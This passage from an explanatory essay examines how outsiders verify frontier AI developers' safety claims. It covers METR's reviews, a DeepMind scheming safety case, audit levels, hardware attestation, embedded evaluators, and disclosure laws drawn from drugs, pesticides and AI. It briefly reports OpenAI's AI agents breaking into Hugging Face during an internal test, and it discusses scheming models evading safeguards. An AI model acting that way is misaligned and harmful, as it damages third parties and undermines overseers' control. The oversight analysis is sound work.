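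METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would omit METR's most important finding, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic, so even a reviewer with good access depends on the company's candour.

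Anthropic could have vetoed both 2026 reviews but didn't. In March, METR only reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May, Anthropic asked for no redactions. Since Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR still wants to end the veto, and rightly, because a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften the text without being asked.

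### Reviewing a safety case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that had to rely mostly on public documents, whereas METR could question Anthropic for weeks. The reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft near the end.

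DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would escape notice. But they suggest that a single bad change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. DeepMind had not supported its claim with examples or detailed analysis.

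The reviewers had trouble working out even what DeepMind was claiming. Its paper didn't define severe harm, so they wrote their own definition. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. Engineers in other industries base safety cases on documents that identify hazards and estimate risks. The reviewers didn't know whether DeepMind had withheld such documents or never written them.

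A developer can remove that last uncertainty without publishing anything sensitive. Wherever its argument relies on withheld evidence, it can mark the omission, name the kind of evidence, and explain its role. For example, it might write that an unpublished hazard analysis is the only support for its third claim, or that the analysis merely confirms published tests. Readers would then know how much of the argument they could check, and reviewers would know what to ask for. Anthropic marks its redactions where they occur, but readers have needed METR to tell them which ones matter.

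### How much assurance an audit gives

Either of these reviews could be called an audit, although they gave outsiders very different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much an auditor had to rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly facts about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
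| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and practices, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

By this standard, METR's reviews were far from AAL-4. If Anthropic had lied consistently on the checklist, METR would probably not have found out.

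Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and they want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An audit of the whole company might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors. Companies and auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between the two. Another body would audit the auditors, as one already does for accountants in the US.

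The paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its proposals. This is a good reason to want independent checks on the auditors too, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### Secure hardware that records a test

Auditors would have to trust companies less if they could verify which test a machine had run on which model. Some processors have a secure mode that prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing what they are processing. They also contain a secret key from the manufacturer, which lets them sign statements that nobody else should be able to forge.

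To test a model this way, the developer and the tester agree on a program. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the tester supplies the questions. Inside the secure area, the machine calculates a separate fingerprint for the program, the model and the questions. A fingerprint is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The machine then runs the test and signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, a process called attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The tester never sees the model, and the developer can't train its next model on the questions because it never sees them.

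Attestation already adds little computing overhead. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the secure mode on one of Nvidia's leading AI chips slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%. But attestation relies on nobody tampering with the machine, and the developer being checked may own it. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 worth of equipment could extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The researchers also used such keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's chips. A test is therefore more convincing if it runs in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, though the developer may be unwilling to send its most valuable model there.

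### Mathematical proof that a test was run

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for trusted hardware. It lets a reader check that someone did a calculation correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. This is possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead choose a random column r of zeros and ones, calculate A(Br) and Cr, and see whether they match, which takes about 3n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time, so the chance that 20 such checks all miss the error is at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. When n is 10,000, the 20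 checks take about 6 billion steps instead of a trillion.

This method, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, requires the checker to see the matrices. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related ideas to numbers that stay hidden from the checker. They reduce the checker's work but greatly increase the developer's. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang described a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the results for 5,000 harmful requests would take 1,250 hours on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 11 years. A company could divide the work among many machines, and newer methods may be faster, but zero-knowledge proofs still require far more computation than attestation.

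Neither technique can show that a developer ran the right test. A valid proof might show only that a filter blocked 5,000 requests that no serious attacker would make, or that a grading program marked answers as safe, even if the program was careless and the answers were dangerous. A developer could also publish only the proof of its best test, unless the tester or another independent party counts the tests run. A test in which people attack a model over weeks is harder to write as a fixed program.

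The proof also applies only to the model that the machine tested. To show that customers get the same model with the same filter, the company would need attestation from the computers that serve them. Even then, requests sent to a computer outside the system would leave no record, so someone still has to check whether requests can reach such computers.

### The British institute loses access

The UK AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before their release, but British law doesn't let it require developers to submit them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in early September 2026 to submit its latest model. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would be able to review the most capable models.

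On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, US tests of earlier models must have finished early enough for the institute to do its own before release. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published Kelly's article.

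A government can reasonably want to see its own companies' models first. But the institute is apparently an unusually skilled tester, and its findings are most useful while the developer can still delay a release. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the institute could not insist on access that early.

A legal right to evidence would help only if officials used it, and Europe's medicines regulator apparently never asked for many of the Tamiflu reports.

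### Leaving without telling anyone

Reviewers who need a company's consent also have to consider whether it will invite them back. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's other reviews, where companies could.

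But any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw what METR had found. This is the same problem as the silent manager in Dye's model, except that here an auditor is involved. Companies could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

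METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its frankness makes those conclusions easier to weigh, but under better rules an auditor wouldn't have to make these compromises. A company that joins an audit should have to accept that the auditor will disclose any withdrawal.

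### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that developers may run models internally without the safeguards in the public versions, so their published tests may not represent how they use the models themselves.

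The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack also suffered from a lack of time. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

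On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company had begun giving such access to a METR team, which would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

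Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. A partnership could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise a client, because a consulting firm may have much more to lose from a damaged partnership than from one cancelled audit. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the direct payment, but the nonprofits would still need access.

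METR's team at Anthropic is limited by its small size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but their silence about everything else shouldn't be taken as approval.

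OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training, and later its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
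| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with access only to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The programme appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators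 but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

That conclusion seems right on the published terms. An employee can usually discover a problem by overhearing a conversation or reading a colleague's complaint, whereas an evaluator who has to request each document needs to know roughly what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims. This should produce clearer results than a general inspection, but only about those claims. If OpenAI chose the claims, it could leave out the one it was least sure of.

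Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish information from a conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also lets the company withhold confirmation of something embarrassing. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

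Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals, but OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing exactly what its staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

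## Laws that require publication, and what they have achieved

Evaluators inside an AI company can see only what the company agrees to show them, but a law can require disclosure. US drug companies have been subject to such a law since 2007, long enough for researchers to measure its effects. The first comparable laws for AI are very recent, so most of the evidence on how well they might work comes from medicines and pesticides.

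### Posting trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, except the earliest and smallest. Whoever runs such a trial must register it on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and must normally post the results there within a year of measuring the main outcome in the last participant. The results are tables showing who took part, the main and secondary outcomes, and any harmful events, as Gottfried (2026) explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. The public should therefore be able to find the results of a disappointing trial even if a journal rejects it.

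The law seems to have worked very well for trials that companies submit to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions.

| | 101 trials from before the law | 41 trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
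| Results posted on the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Published in a journal | 90% | 100% |
| How many times as likely favourable trials were to be published without a misleading interpretation | 2.5 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a value of 1 would mean no bias. The sample of newer trials is small, so the figure of 1.2 is compatible with values from 0.84 to 1.72. Leading journals began requiring registration in 2005, which may partly explain the change in the first row. But they didn't require researchers to post results on the registry, so the law is the most likely explanation for the rise from 10% to 100%.

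Compliance is much worse among trials in general. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 36% had no results on the registry. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time.

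The two studies are compatible. A company that wants a drug approved has to send the FDA its trials anyway and has good reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A hospital doctor who has finished a trial of 57 people, the median size in DeVito's sample, may have no further dealings with the FDA and nobody to fill in the results tables.

### Ten letters and no recorded fine

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day if it doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. In July 2026, the agency's public list (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*) contained eight such notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The ten notices amount to about one for every 250 trials that DeVito and colleagues found in breach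 in 2019 alone.

The few notices may have had some effect. The FDA records a response letter for six of the eight on the list, dated between about three and a half and ten months after the notice. The agency also sends preliminary warnings, which it leaves off the list. According to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024), the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to publish those too, arguing that the publicity would make enforcement more effective.

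In March 2026 the FDA took a milder step and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. FDA officials said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That is somewhat better than the 36% in 2019, though the two counts used different criteria. The maximum fines on 3,000 trials for a year would total almost $11 billion, but nobody expects the agency to impose them. A modest fine that sponsors expected to pay would probably achieve more.

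The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely do, but many of the missing results come from universities, where lack of time is at least as plausible an explanation. Helping universities with the paperwork might work better than threatening them.

The law also covers only part of the world's research. Thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials without results on the registry in October 2020, but the American law applied to only four of those trials, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The number covered was probably higher, because a US court had ruled that February that the duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, and the tracking tool used for the count didn't yet reflect the ruling.

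Posting results on the registry lets outsiders compare them with the journal article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for large, late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials, though many of the discrepancies may be trivial.

### Releasing the regulator's files

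The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has gone further than the US registry by publishing companies' clinical study reports, the long documents that the Cochrane reviewers wanted for Tamiflu. It adopted the policy in 2014 and published the first reports in October 2016. A company proposes redactions, and the agency decides whether to accept them.

Companies had argued for years that releasing clinical reports would give away their secrets. But when they had to justify each redaction to EMA, it accepted only about a quarter of those proposed on commercial grounds, according to its report on the first year. The redactions left in place affected about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. In 2020 the EU's highest court also rejected the argument that clinical reports are confidential unless somebody shows otherwise.

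But the policy depended on the agency having enough staff. EMA suspended publication in December 2018, as Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and for years it made an exception only for Covid-19 medicines. The backlog came to more than 1,800 applications, according to an EMA presentation. The agency resumed with new active substances that its experts assessed from September 2023 onwards, according to its *Clinical data publication*. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* states that the agency must now publish the redacted reports within 120 days of the experts' opinion.

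*Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* (Quigley, 2024) set out a plan to extend the policy in 2025 to all new applications except those for generic drugs and similar copies. The plan includes drugs the agency refused and drugs companies withdrew, both of which were missing from the FDA's antidepressant files. Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant who advises companies on the policy, writes that the wider scope has applied since April 2025.

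The FDA has recently begun to publish its "complete response letters", which tell companies why the agency won't approve a drug in its current form. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of these letters with some passages redacted, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*.

Before that, the public usually had to rely on the company's own account of why the FDA had refused to approve a drug. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. For 11 of the letters, the company had issued no press release. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

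Companies now have less to gain by leaving things out, because anyone can check their statements against the FDA's letters. Analysts told BioSpace that companies have become more forthcoming about the agency's decisions since it began publishing the letters. This is only the impression of a few people, but repeating Lurie's comparison could test it.

Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and the law on how agencies act. Publication may also hinder discussion between the agency and companies, according to *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The competitive-harm argument is stronger here than for most outcome data, because a rival can learn from a letter which approach failed and avoid paying to repeat it. But the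 rival would also avoid giving patients a drug that another company already knows doesn't work.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because IARC used only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also relied on manufacturers' unpublished studies.

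Anthony Tweedale had already asked EFSA for two of the studies behind its safe daily limit. Four members of the European Parliament later requested the cancer studies. EFSA gave them a lot of raw data but withheld the methods sections and the discussion of the results, saying that releasing these could harm the companies' commercial interests.

The EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases on 7 March 2019. Under EU law, the public interest in information on emissions into the environment automatically outweighs commercial interests. EFSA argued that the studies weren't about emissions, because laboratories had given the animals doses unrelated to what farmers spray. The court disagreed, reasoning that a weedkiller is meant to be released into the environment and that the public has a right to know what its release could do as well as how much is released. Because the rule is automatic,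 the court didn't have to decide how much publication would harm the companies. The rulings are therefore of little use to somebody who wants test data on a drug, a car or an AI filter.

Outsiders were using the raw data before the rulings. In 2017 Christopher Portier, a statistician, wrote to the European Commission that he had found eight increases in tumours that the authorities had overlooked. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency did not change their conclusions. Portier had advised the international agency's panel and was a paid expert for people suing over glyphosate so, like the manufacturers, he was not neutral. There was also a statistical objection to his findings. Researchers who look for 20 kinds of tumour in both sexes make 40 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold they will find about two false alarms per study even if the chemical is harmless.

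In 2021 two scientists in Vienna, Armen Nersesyan and Siegfried Knasmüller, assessed 53 of the companies' studies of genetic damage for a campaign group that had obtained them from EFSA. They considered only two reliable. Publication let critics say which tests they objected to and why, and let regulators answer them on the same evidence. The dispute continued, and in 2023 the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

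### Declaring a study before it starts

In 2017, more than a million Europeans signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to rely only on published studies. The EU responded to the second demand with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021 and covers pesticides, genetically modified crops, food additives and other products that EFSA assesses.

EFSA now publishes the studies supporting an application early in its assessment, when critics can still influence the result. A company can ask EFSA to keep certain information confidential, mainly its manufacturing process, its suppliers and business strategy, and the exact composition of the product, but it must show that publishing each item could significantly harm the company. Safety findings don't qualify for confidentiality. If EFSA's conclusions about health or the environment depend on a confidential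 item, EFSA can publish that item too.

The regulation also covers studies that companies never submit. Before a study begins, both the company and the laboratory must notify EFSA. If the company leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, the application is invalid. The company can reapply with the missing study, but EFSA waits six months before considering the new application. A similar delay applies if a company includes a study it never declared. For most companies, six months of lost sales is a more credible threat than the FDA's fines, because EFSA can impose the delay by not starting its review.

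This partly solves Dye's problem, in which outsiders can't tell whether a manager has anything to hide, because EFSA knows which results to expect. EFSA still can't detect a study that a company and its laboratory both conceal, or one that the company ran for some other purpose.

Such omissions were common enough to justify the rule. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén looked at 35 studies that companies had submitted to American regulators on how pesticides affect the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of them to the European authorities. The duty to declare studies covers only those begun since March 2021, and pesticide applications take years, so it is too early to know how much difference the rule has made.

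### What AI laws require

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

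California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of the developer's risk policy and its report on each model, where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The risk policy, and a summary of each new model's risk assessments and their results |
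| What the government gets | The full policy and the full report | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents |
| What the developer may remove from the public version | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken its safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
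| Who can compare the public version with the original | The EU's AI Office | Nobody as a matter of routine |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European report is the more informative of the two. Measure 7.3 of the code requires a developer to describe its safeguards and their limitations, and to give at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test. Random examples would help an official notice the careless grading or easy questions that can make a filter look good. But Measure 10.2 requires only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards in the public version. The AI Office can see what a developer has removed, but the code doesn't require it to approve the redactions before publication, whereas EMA does approve them for drugs.

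In California, the developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general could presumably demand that version in an investigation. Until then, only the company decides whether its redactions are justified. Section 22757.12 of the law requires a developer's policy to cover how it applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate, but it doesn't specify any test or figure, so a developer could comply without publishing a false negative rate.

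SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own policies. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its policy seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had to publish the policy and follow it. But companies write these policies themselves and can make them vaguer, and SaferAI had already found some companies' policies becoming weaker before the law took effect.

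New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, including on redactions, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers will also have to send the state confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Neither state's law requires an outsider to check a developer's claims, but Illinois's SB 315 addresses this gap with independent audits. An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own policy would have to approve a bad safeguard if the policy allowed it.

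None of these laws appears to have led to a fine yet. The EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Developers have published risk policies in response to California's law, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the quarterly summaries because the state keeps them confidential.

The laws also concentrate on catastrophes. In California, the threshold is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot's failures to help suicidal teenagers in separate incidents would not reach it. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That count will be of little use for judging how well the safeguard works, because a chatbot that refers 1,000 people may have missed 100 others or 10,000.

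### The federal framework

The US has no comparable federal law on AI disclosure. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials had finished a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part.

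Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for testing and called the process "productive". Readers can't tell what the testers looked for, whether they found anything, or what result would have made them object. Tesla benefited from a similar arrangement in 2017, when a road safety agency vouched for Autosteer using data that nobody else could see.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But it could list the companies that took part, the subjects tested and the date of each test without helping developers cheat or helping attackers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

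On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody could use it to make a company publish an auditor's finding that its safeguards didn't work.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

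Economists have a serious objection to disclosure laws: a company can avoid publishing a bad result by not running the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed it in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) for companies that must spend money to learn how dangerous their products are.

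Suppose a company sells a filter that catches either 90% or 50% of harmful requests. The two are equally likely, and the company doesn't know which is true. Customers will pay $9 million for a filter they know catches 90%, $5 million for one they know catches 50%, and $7 million for one that could be either. A test that always correctly shows which it is costs $0.5 million.

If the law requires companies to publish any test they run, customers will believe a company that says it has no result, and will pay it $7 million. A company that tests has an even chance of being paid $9 million or $5 million. That also averages $7 million, but the company has to pay for the test, so on average it earns more by not testing.

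Without a law, companies test whether customers are sceptical or trusting. Sceptical customers assume that a silent company has a bad result and pay it only $5 million, so a company that hasn't tested is better off testing. Trusting customers pay a silent company $7 million, so a company that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one.

| Rule | Without a test | With a test, on average | What happens |
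|---|---|---|---|
| No law, sceptical customers | $5 million | $6.5 million | Companies test, and customers can infer every result |
| No law, trusting customers | $7 million | $7.5 million | Companies test and hide the bad results |
| Companies must publish any test they run | $7 million | $6.5 million | Companies don't test |
| Companies must test and publish | Illegal | $6.5 million | Companies test, and customers see every result |

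The third row shows the objection, which is that a law meant to inform customers leaves sceptical ones knowing less than they would with no law. But many people in the experiments by Jin and colleagues were too trusting, so the second row is probably closer to real life. There the law stops companies from deceiving customers, but as a result nobody knows which filters are bad.

The example leaves out the best reason to test, which is that a company can repair what it finds. Suppose $1 million would turn a bad filter into a good one. Before paying for the test, a company that tests has $9 million half the time and $8 million the other half. After paying for it, the company averages $8 million, compared with $7 million if it doesn't test, so it will test even though it has to publish. In this example, the objection holds only if the repair costs more than $3 million. The objection is therefore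 strongest for faults that are expensive to fix, which are often the ones the public most needs to know about.

Lawsuits make the problem worse, because a company that knows about a fault and sells the product anyway is in a weaker position in court than one that never looked. Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk that AI developers will avoid examining their own practices closely if they expect to have to publish what they find.

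### Requiring the test as well

A law can require both testing and publication, as American drug law does. The FDA won't approve a drug without convincing trials, and companies must post results in a registry. Gottfried points out that the duty to post results doesn't regulate how companies design or run trials. Because approval depends on trials, drug companies can't avoid the registry by not testing, so their experience doesn't show whether a disclosure law on its own would reduce testing.

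Europe requires AI developers both to test and to publish, to some extent. The duty to test comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. In California, it comes mostly from the developer's own policy, so a company with embarrassing test results could promise fewer tests the next year, as long as it published and justified the change.

A duty to test also needs enforcement. After approving a drug, the FDA often requires further studies of its safety or benefits. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports more favourable findings from a leading medical journal. Companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had such obligations, and had published most of the results. Both can be true,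 because a study can finish years late and still count as complete. Late results are less useful for AI than for drugs, since a developer may have replaced the model before the study ends.

A test that the law requires may also be too easy. If the law requires only that a developer test its filter, 60 simple requests would satisfy it. A regulator could set a minimum number of tests and require testers with certain skills, but attackers change their methods faster than officials change regulations. The regulator might do better to require each developer to declare its tests in advance, as pesticide companies now do, and let officials object to a weak plan before the developer knows the result.

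### What developers should disclose, and when

Early proposals for AI disclosure focused on new models. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, experts called for developers to publish test results, red-teaming findings, forecasts of future risks, and plans for dealing with those risks. They also wanted outside audits or whistleblower protection, because otherwise the companies would be assessing themselves. Voluntary promises had not been enough, as Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

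A duty to publish when a model is released is easy to enforce because everyone can see the release. But it doesn't cover earlier internal use. A developer may use a model for months, with access to the company's code and computers, before customers see it, and may never release it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no system card was due. Careful work is also harder around a release, because staff are already rushing to finish the product and will be under pressure to finish the report too.

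Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer regular reports on internal use, at least every 90 days and sooner if something important changes. They suggest questions for the reports to answer about what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. Developers would publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. For example, a developer could tell a regulator at once that it was training a new family of models, and tell the public after a short delay.

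Knowing that companies will resist a long list, the researchers pick four questions to answer first.

- What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- How many of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

These four questions are sensible, but a developer could answer them all without giving any evidence that its safeguards work. The full list includes a question that would produce such evidence, about how the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and it should be among the first four. A developer could answer it with just the number of attempts, the hours spent and the share of attempts that succeeded.

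Regular reports have their own problems. Someone has to decide what counts as an important change, and usually only the company knows about it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find the reports hard to verify. They think developers have little reason to mislead, since a false statement would stay on record, but that deters developers only if someone is likely to discover that the statement was false.

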